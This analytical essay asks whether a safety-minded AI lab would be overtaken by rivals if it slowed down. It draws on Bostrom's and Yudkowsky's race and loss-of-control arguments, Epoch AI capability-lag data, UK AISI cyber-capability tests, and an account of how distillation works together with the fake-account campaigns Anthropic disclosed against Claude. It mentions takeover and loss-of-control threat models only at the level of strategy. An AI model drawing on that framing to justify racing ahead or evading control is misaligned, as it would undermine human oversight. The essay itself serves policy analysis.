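# Whether a safety-minded AI lab will be overtaken: how close competing developers are and what follows from it

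## The argument that a careful lab will be overtaken

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and people at several of them warn that such systems could escape human control. Many of the same people think no company can act on this warning by itself. They argue that the leading developers are only months apart, so a lab that slows down for safety will be overtaken by one that does not. Some use this argument to justify staying at the front, and others use it to call for laws that would slow everyone at once. According to Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI leaders risk falling behind if they slow down and losing control if they press ahead.

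OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the usual example of the careful lab. Former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as a stated purpose. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Their competitors include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. The Chinese developers publish many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

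The *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given date and the developers that make them. A *lead* is the number of months between one developer reaching a level of capability and the next developer reaching it. A *follower* is a developer that reaches a level after another developer has demonstrated it. A *capability gap* is the difference in points between two developers' models on the same scale at the same date. If progress speeds up, a lead can stay at six months while the capability gap grows.

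### The premises

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Leads are short.
2. Some developer close behind the leader takes less care.
3. Enough care costs the leader more time than its lead.
4. It matters who reaches a dangerous level of capability first, or it matters that anyone careless reaches it at all.
5. Nothing binds the rivals to slow down too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made nearly all of this argument in one paragraph of his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He supposed that designing, building and testing a way to control an AI takes six months after the rest of the system is fully functional. In a tight race, a team that does this work might lose the lead to a less careful developer, and perhaps with it the ability to influence what happens next. This work comes last because Bostrom was worried about control methods that nobody can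 invent or install until the system is highly developed. If a lab can do the same work while building the rest of the system, the delay shrinks and premise 3 may fail. Bostrom also noted that a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and would stay slower until someone found a better method.

Premise 2 is more likely to hold as the number of competitors grows. Bostrom expected that with enough competitors, at least one would be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of n rivals independently has a chance p of being reckless, the probability that at least one is reckless is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10 per cent, that is 27 per cent for three rivals and 65 per cent for ten. Assuming independence favours the argument, though. Developers hire from one another, sell to the same customers and often operate under the same laws, so they may well be similarly careful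 or careless.

Premise 4 joins two different concerns. People who care about *who* arrives usually have a country in mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will give a decisive military advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* finds that this reasoning assumes AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for an advantage big enough to dominate the world. If AI could not do this, coming second would be a much smaller loss.

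Other people care only whether someone careless builds advanced AI, not who it is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish three dangers of a race between states: a rival overtakes you, the race triggers a war, or humanity loses control of AI. Loss of control would be a disaster whichever country's system caused it. They also expect that trying to be first would risk a race to the bottom, in which competition lowers safety standards. The race itself would then help make premise 2 true.

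Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, largely accepts premise 5 as a description of the present and wants to change it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that a coordinated strategy would gain this time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Of his three steps, Anthropic committed on its own only to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. The steps that would limit speed depend on other companies and on governments, so he was asking for a common rule that limits every competing developer at once.

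The argument also assumes that the leading lab is careful to begin with, though people rarely state this premise. Axios quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." If he is right, an overtaking would change which company leads but little else.

### Being passed and being followed

People tend to treat two separate worries as one. The first is that a rival will pass the careful lab. The second is that the careful lab will stay ahead, but a careless follower will reach the same dangerous level a few months later.

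In Bostrom's six-month case, a careless rival overtakes the careful lab only if the delay for safety work is longer than the lab's lead. A longer lead or quicker safety work would keep the lab from being overtaken.

Even a lab that keeps its lead will find it hard to stop others from reaching the same capabilities later. The best-known statement of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Yudkowsky (2022) made it in *AGI Ruin*, whose title refers to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do so, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps improving and being published. He did not derive either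 number from data, and both are best read as guesses about the order of magnitude.

Elsewhere in the same list he gave a shorter deadline. He argued that a lab that built only something weak and safe would achieve nothing, because Facebook AI Research, Meta's laboratory, would destroy the world six months later. He picked that laboratory because he thought its leaders openly disdained talk of safety. He thought joint restraint by all the powerful actors would only postpone the deadline, because better hardware and software would keep bringing the same capability within reach of weaker actors unless progress in both stopped worldwide.

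In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, dismissed the point as an answer to "a particular bad plan", that of simply deciding not to build AGI. Another commenter thought he dismissed it too quickly. That seems right, because if the deadline is real, it applies just as much to a lab that does build AGI and builds it well.

This worry is hard to dismiss because the follower's arrival date does not depend on how careful the leader was. Care makes the leader's own system safe, but the leader then has only the length of its lead to act before the follower arrives. Yudkowsky's answer was a "pivotal act", a single very large intervention that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system, but he denied that any AI weak enough to be harmless could carry one out. Bostrom hoped that a frontrunner with a long enough lead could use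 it to bring about global coordination.

Amodei's answer relies more on changing how the follower behaves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that carefully built systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. He also expects competitors to adopt published safety methods and to copy responsible practices that help a rival recruit. He calls this kind of competition, which raises safety standards, a "race to the top", and says explicitly that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. If it works, premise 2 no longer holds and the length of the lead matters less.

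### Four developers and one delay

Suppose developer A leads, and developers B, C and D are 3, 5 and 7 months behind it. If nobody slows down, A reaches some dangerous level of capability in month 0, B in month 3, C in month 5 and D in month 7. Suppose A then spends extra time on safety before crossing that level, while the others don't slow down. A's margin over each follower is that follower's lag minus A's delay, and a negative margin means the follower reaches the level first.

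| A's months of safety work | Who passes A | A's margin over D | A's margin over B if B, C and D are 18, 20 and 22 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody; A arrives 1 month before B | 5 months | 16 months |
| 4 | B, by 1 month | 3 months | 14 months |
| 6 | B by 3 months, C by 1 month | 1 month | 12 months |

Whether delaying for safety work is harmful depends on which developer is careless. If it is B, two months of safety work do no harm, but four months put B ahead of A. If it is D, A still arrives before D after six months of work, and the labs that pass A are careful ones. The claim that a careful lab will be overtaken is therefore about one particular rival, and a count of the companies within half a year of the front is not enough to establish it.

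If D is still the careless lab, A's delay also matters when D follows A rather than overtaking it. D arrives in month 7 in every row, so the delay affects only how long the world has a safe system before it has an unsafe one. That is seven months if A doesn't delay and one month if A takes six. Each month A spends making its system safe leaves one less month to use that system to prepare for D. A lab can therefore stay in first place and still lose nearly all the benefit of being first.

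With an 18-month lead, nobody passes A in any row. Other developers still follow A, which remains a problem, but D now arrives in month 22, so A can spend half a year on safety and still have 16 months before D arrives. This result depends on the careful lab being in front. If a careless developer has the 18-month lead, the careful lab is already behind, and slowing down by six months does not change who arrives first.

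The example assumes that the followers' speed stays fixed, but real followers' speed would change. Some of their progress comes from copying the leader, so a slower leader may slow them as well. They may also push harder when they see a chance to pass, and formal race models include that kind of response.

### What "continuous" means

People sometimes state premise 1 by saying that the field is continuous, meaning that on a given date there is no wide gap in capability between one developer and the next. A field with developers 0, 3, 5 and 7 months behind the leader is continuous in this sense, while one with lags of 0, 18, 20 and 22 months is not. Whether a gap counts as wide depends on how long a delay the leading lab needs, since a three-month gap is enough for a lab that needs only two months.

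This claim neither implies nor follows from the claim that AI progress is smooth *over time*, with no sudden jumps. One developer could improve smoothly while staying 18 months ahead of everyone else. Or a new training method could raise capabilities abruptly, and developers would still be close together if they all copied it within weeks.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described an argument he had heard. People said that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project could hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, so AI should resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects. This argument combines two separate ideas, one about how suddenly technology advances and the other about how innovations are spread among rivals. Kokotajlo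 argued against it but later added a note saying that his argument had contained a big mistake, so the post is better evidence of what people were arguing than of who was right.

The two claims affect each other. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom reasoned from the speed of the "takeoff", the passage from human-level to far superhuman AI. If it takes days or weeks, one project will probably finish before the next begins, but if it takes many years, several will go through it at the same time. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed about the fast case in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on that chapter. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed rapidly. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated much the same question in 2008.

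Bostrom also worked through an intermediate case, in which the takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months early. It takes nine months for the AI to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more for it to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, while its rival's AI does not start doing most of its own improvement until month 15. The capability gap becomes enormous even though the lead stays at six months and there is no sudden jump.

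### Lags in earlier technology races

In the same chapter, Bostrom looked at how long the lead lasted in six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country followed the first after about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for putting a person into space, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects.

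The average hides a wide split. Three of the six lags are four months or less, and the other three are three years or more. A project that spent an extra six months on safety would have lost its lead in three of these races and easily kept it in the other three. Six races are also a small sample, and all of them were between two states building heavy hardware, so they are weak evidence of what software companies will do.

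Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might resemble AI more closely, because they don't require building a factory first. He gave the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics published its two central ideas in 1976 and 1978, but it later emerged that cryptographers at Britain's communications security agency had known them since the early 1970s. The agency had an internal lead, the part of a lead that outsiders cannot see. An AI developer has one whenever its best model is unreleased.

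He listed several things that help a country or company catch up: espionage, public information, fear of losing, and the demonstration that the thing can be done. Globalisation and surveillance might shorten lags further. He still expected some lag to remain, because some projects have better people or better luck, and a rival that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch even when it can watch the leader closely.

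The fusion bomb also shows how much a lag depends on what counts as the same achievement. Thirty-six months is the time from the first American test in November 1952 to the Soviet test of a comparable two-stage design in November 1955. But in August 1953 the Soviet Union had tested a smaller device that used some fusion, and by that standard the American lead was nine months.

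## How far apart the developers are

Researchers measure the distance between developers either as a capability gap, in points, or as a lag, the number of months since the leading models first reached a follower's current score. A lab deciding how long it can delay without being overtaken needs to know the lag, but tests only give scores in points.

Most of the published figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research organisation Epoch AI computes it by combining more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into a single score per model. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

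### Converting points into months

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the best score has risen in nearly a straight line, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI's analysis of September 2026. Earlier data from Epoch AI, which end in December 2025, give about 15 points a year, after a 90 per cent acceleration in April 2024. At the newer rate,

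months behind = 12 × points behind ÷ 14,

so each point is worth a little under a month.

The gap in months depends heavily on how fast the frontier is moving. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a gap of 7 points equaled 14 months of progress. At 14 points a year, the same 7 points equal six months. Followers can therefore look closer in months just because everyone has sped up.

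The two measures can also move separately. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in the edition of the index that Epoch AI used that May. The best model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7. The gap of 6.1 points converts to 5.3 months. The calendar gap was almost the same, because the first model to pass 151.6, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap grew to 7.8 points, which converts to 6.6 months, but the calendar gap grew by only three days.

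The calendar gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The converted gap is an estimate of how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current position at the frontier's usual pace. A lab considering a pause should care more about the converted gap.

### How an 8-point gap became a four-month lag

Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best model of any kind, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11. It also reports an average lag of four months for the same period. These figures look inconsistent at first, because 8 points convert to 6.9 months, or 6.4 if the frontier moves at 15 points a year.

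Most of the difference comes from the definition of catching up. ECI scores are estimates with some error, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time and compares the open-weight model with each earlier leader. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, it counts as having caught up, even if it is tied with the leader or probably behind. When the rule requires a strictly higher score, the average lag grows to six months. A frontier that advances in jumps could easily account for the small difference that remains.

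Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day. If it also counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 1.9 points more, the lag is measured from 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro took first place, and falls to 4.3 months. If it counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro as well, which scored 2.6 points more than Kimi K2.6, the lag is only 2.4 months.

Under the lenient rule, the less evidence there is about a new model, the more easily it counts as level with an old leader, because the error on its score is wider. Six months is the better figure for judging when a rival would overtake a lab that pauses, because a model that comes out ahead in one redraw out of twenty is probably still behind.

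### The record since 2023

Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from an American developer. In Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, with data to December 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. This comparison used yet another rule, treating two models as equal if their scores were within one point. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. In Epoch AI's later scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, a lag of nine months.

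The gap peaked at 14 months largely because progress comes in steps. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and remained the best model until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. A developer that matched GPT-4 in May 2024 did so 14 months after the model's launch, but less than three months after Claude 3 Opus surpassed it. Both figures are correct, but a careful lab would make very different plans depending on which one it used.

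For open-weight models, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and 7 points up to October 2025, compared with four months and 8 points in early 2026. That increase is too small to be strong evidence that the gap is growing. The older average covers almost three years and the newer one five months, and the index changed in between. Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new results can shift the score of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch expects these shifts to be slight, but they can amount to months. Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the May 2026 edition and 10.7 points behind it in the September edition, an increase equivalent to two and a half months.

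Chinese models were seven months behind and open-weight models three over nearly the same years, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The lenient rule for open-weight models probably explains part of the difference. Another part is that Meta, an American company, used to publish some of the best open-weight models. Its Llama 3.1 scored 129.0 in July 2024, when the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data scored 125.3.

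The leading AI model changes often. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after it, from February 2024 to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. None of them led for 100 days.

OpenAI's models among those 17 often replaced earlier OpenAI models. Going by scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, first place passed from one company to another nine times in that period. Between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI held it for all but 39 days. Google DeepMind took it twice, for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that autumn. Some of the changes may not be real, since any increase counts, however small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026 by 0.8 points, which is less than the error on its score of about three points either way.

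The leading companies already overtake one another every few months, and companies that lost first place usually regained it within a few months. A lab that expects disaster if it is overtaken needs to explain why the next time would differ from the earlier ones.

### Developer by developer

Epoch AI's September data include models released up to 13 August 2026. The main developers stood as follows on that date, with the gaps between them converted into time at 14 points a year.

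| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months behind, converted | Months since the frontier passed that score | Months behind on 19 February 2026, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
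| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 19.9 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 10.2 | no model yet |
| MiniMax (China) | M3 | 147.8 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
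| Mistral AI (France) | Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 19.8 | 17.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of the other developers. Each had two models above 161 points, and no other developer had one above 157.4. OpenAI led Moonshot by 4.4 points, equivalent to almost four months. The error ranges for their best models overlap by less than a point, so the gap is probably real. The developers behind the top two formed a continuum. Three American and three Chinese companies were within 2.2 points of one another, and from there down to MiniMax, no gap between one developer and the next was much wider than three points.

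The date of this comparison favours the followers, however. All six companies in that pack had released their best model within the previous four weeks, while the frontier had not moved since 9 June. On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, Google DeepMind was third, and the gap between it and OpenAI was 7.1 points, or six months.

How many developers would overtake a careful lab during a pause can depend heavily on when the pause starts. Suppose Anthropic had stopped improving its models while everyone else advanced at 14 points a year. A six-month stop would have let five developers pass it starting from the August positions, but only OpenAI starting from the July positions, four weeks earlier. A four-month stop would have dropped it one place from either date, so the extra two months would have changed its rank only from the August positions.

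The membership of the leading group also changes. In February, Google DeepMind was within 1.6 points of first place and Meta was 23 points behind. By August they were two points apart. Google DeepMind fell partly because of what it chose to release. Flash is its line of smaller models, and its latest Pro model in the data dates from February. Meta recovered mostly through one release, Muse Spark, which cut its gap from 25.5 points to 6 in April 2026. A company may therefore appear far behind only because it hasn't released anything for a year.

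These lags compare each developer with the best existing model. Comparing them instead with the trend line that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier leaders would add 1.7 months to every converted figure, because by mid-August the best actual score was two points below that line.

### Tests that disagree

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, makes the distance look much smaller. It reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models on a leaderboard where people see two answers and vote for the better one. Such leaderboards usually use chess-style ratings, and a percentage gap between these has little meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing any votes. If ratings are near 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which means that the stronger model wins about 56 per cent of the votes.

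People voting on everyday answers may also miss the abilities that worry safety researchers. Two models can both write a good letter even if only one can break into a network. Epoch AI leaves chess-style ratings out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem once models get nearly everything right. If the leader scores 98 per cent and the follower 96, the test has few questions left that could separate them, so the gap in scores will be small even if the gap in ability is large. Mixing easy and hard benchmarks helps, but only while some of the hard ones remain unsolved.

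The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used outside data on more general capabilities, also found that the lag had narrowed, to between four and eight months. Epoch's open-weight averages show the lag widening, although neither change is large.

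The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this range as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse on it than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been among the best models at cyberattacks even when new.

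AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. The pattern is still plausible, because matching a leader is easier on short tasks than on long ones. GLM-5.2's lag on the ECI was 6.9 months at release, closer to its lag on the ranges than to its lag on the narrow tasks. AISI also did little to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag on these tests may be slightly shorter.

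A follower can be much further behind on the hardest tasks than its average score suggests. Kimi K3 was only about 5 points from the top on the ECI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not manage the hardest levels and was far behind the leading American models.

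A lag can be measured only once the follower has caught up, which biases every average toward short lags. If one model can do something that no rival can, its lead is at least the time elapsed so far, and nobody knows how much longer it will last. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its lag figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first on the hardest tasks, so the average lag probably understates the lead that matters most.

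### What the public record leaves out

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, and suspects that open-weight developers optimise harder for the public ones. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the published one. Developers may also publish only the results that suit them. To limit the effect of this, Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

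A larger uncertainty is the internal lead. All the lags above run from one release to another, so they leave out the time for which each developer holds back a finished model. The true lead is therefore

lead between releases + (the leader's holding time − the follower's holding time).

If both developers hold their models back for three months, the public record shows the correct lead. If the leader waits three months and the follower waits one, the record understates the lead by two months.

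The newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead over China to account for unreleased models. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out. Added to the average gap of seven months between releases, this makes the lead nine months. The reasoning is sound, but the two months are the writer's personal judgement, not a calculation, and would change if either side's release habits did.

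Dating models by their release can understate a developer's lead, as it did with OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI's data lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored just below o3. It came 7.5 months after o3's release but more than 11 months after its announcement. The longer gap is an upper limit for this case, since OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it.

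Dating models by their release can also make a trailing developer look slower than it was. xAI published Grok 3 in February 2025, but Epoch AI lists its release as 9 April, which adds seven weeks to xAI's apparent lag.

No comparable estimate exists for one American company's internal lead over another, although these are the rivals most likely to pass a careful lab first. Anthropic's visible lead over OpenAI in August 2026 was 0.7 months. If OpenAI had been holding back a finished model for two months longer than Anthropic had, OpenAI would actually have been ahead. Outsiders can tell which companies are in the leading group, but often not which of them is ahead.

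## Why the followers stay close

Followers stay close partly because following takes less effort than leading. ChinaTalk describes all the ways Chinese developers save effort by trailing American ones as "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another cyclist to reduce wind resistance. Any follower can draft, including an American company a few weeks behind another.

### What followers pick up

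The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something can be done. A developer seeking a breakthrough has to divide its effort among many ideas that may fail, but once one works, its rivals can concentrate on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind had disclosed only the outline of the program, but within seven months a small academic team had built a version that scored 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy where the original scored 90, using perhaps half as much computing power.

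The second example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Several labs had their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek may have trained R1 with a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even if the rumour is right, the true lag would be longer, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement.

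Published methods save a follower some of the research, but it still has to train its own model. Even if it understood a new model perfectly on release day, training might take three months, and the leader would keep improving its own models during that time. Followers also have to work out some of the methods themselves. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could look up what works. Leaders also read their followers' papers, and DeepSeek has published several methods for making models cheaper to train and run.

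People who change employer take unpublished knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, and their new employer gets it as soon as they start work. This movement of staff probably helps American followers more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there.

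Developers also buy training material from the same suppliers. Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks come in RL environments, which grade each attempt automatically. According to ChinaTalk, frontier labs pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, and the suppliers often sell them to more developers at a much lower price some months later. A follower that waits can therefore buy the same material for less.

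Theft could be the fastest channel, because someone who steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) has the finished model at once. But the thief still needs compute to run it and to build the next one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China steals both American methods and finished weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. This is a forecast by people who think compute decides the race, so it isn't evidence that theft would achieve so little.

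### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A rival can do it with any model it can send questions to:

1. The rival collects a large number of tasks, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any reasoning it can see.
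3. It discards bad answers. For code it can do this automatically, by running tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers that are left, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

In the last step, training adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token in the teacher's answer | task and earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss is large when the student finds the teacher's answer surprising. In the original form of distillation, the student instead learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. These contain more information than the finished text, but an outside customer usually gets only the text.

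Distillation can require little text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. On a test of competition mathematics, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. A good teacher model therefore doesn't make up for a student model that is too small. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise says that the result depends partly on how many outputs the follower obtains and partly on its training compute.

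Epoch AI used these and similar results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On one mathematics benchmark, distillation cut the compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude, but on a set of hard science questions the reduction was only several-fold. For broad ability, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the reduction is several-fold but less than tenfold. A follower probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

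### The disclosed campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there reach it through resellers that run thousands of fake accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three of these developers of generating over 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger numbers and named more companies. All the counts are minimums, and the daily averages are the counts divided by the length of the period.

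| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
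| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | | |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day. If the September total includes that traffic, at least 122 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, more than 2 million a day. Either the campaign sped up a great deal or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

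Distillation can begin almost as soon as a new model is released. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Collecting enough answers, training on them and releasing the result takes months.

Some companies used Claude for more than generating training text. Alibaba had it help build reinforcement learning environments and research model architecture, and Z.ai had it grade answers and filter data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's replies as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

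None of the accused companies seems to have published a detailed reply. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In June it had also not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Chen and Zhang's article in that newspaper, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In its September report, Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

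*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry, responding to an advisory from American agencies, called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The description of distillation is accurate, but it doesn't address the fake accounts. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies considered this use a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation.

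The counts come only from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and favours tighter limits on chip sales to China. Other evidence supports the claim that the practice exists, but does not confirm its scale. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers and said they had mined American models since 2024. The Jamestown Foundation found openly published Chinese papers on distilling models without permission. Analysts have also compared which words different models overuse, and the patterns suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, although Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such comparisons deserve.

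### Why a large compute advantage buys a modest lead

American labs have far more compute than Chinese ones, so it may seem odd that they are only months ahead. The reason is that everyone's compute is growing quickly. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by how much the current methods get out of it. Suppose that two developers use equally good methods, that the leader has R times as much compute, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level once growth has made up for the ratio, which happens when g raised to the power of the lead equals R. So

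lead in years = log R ÷ log g.

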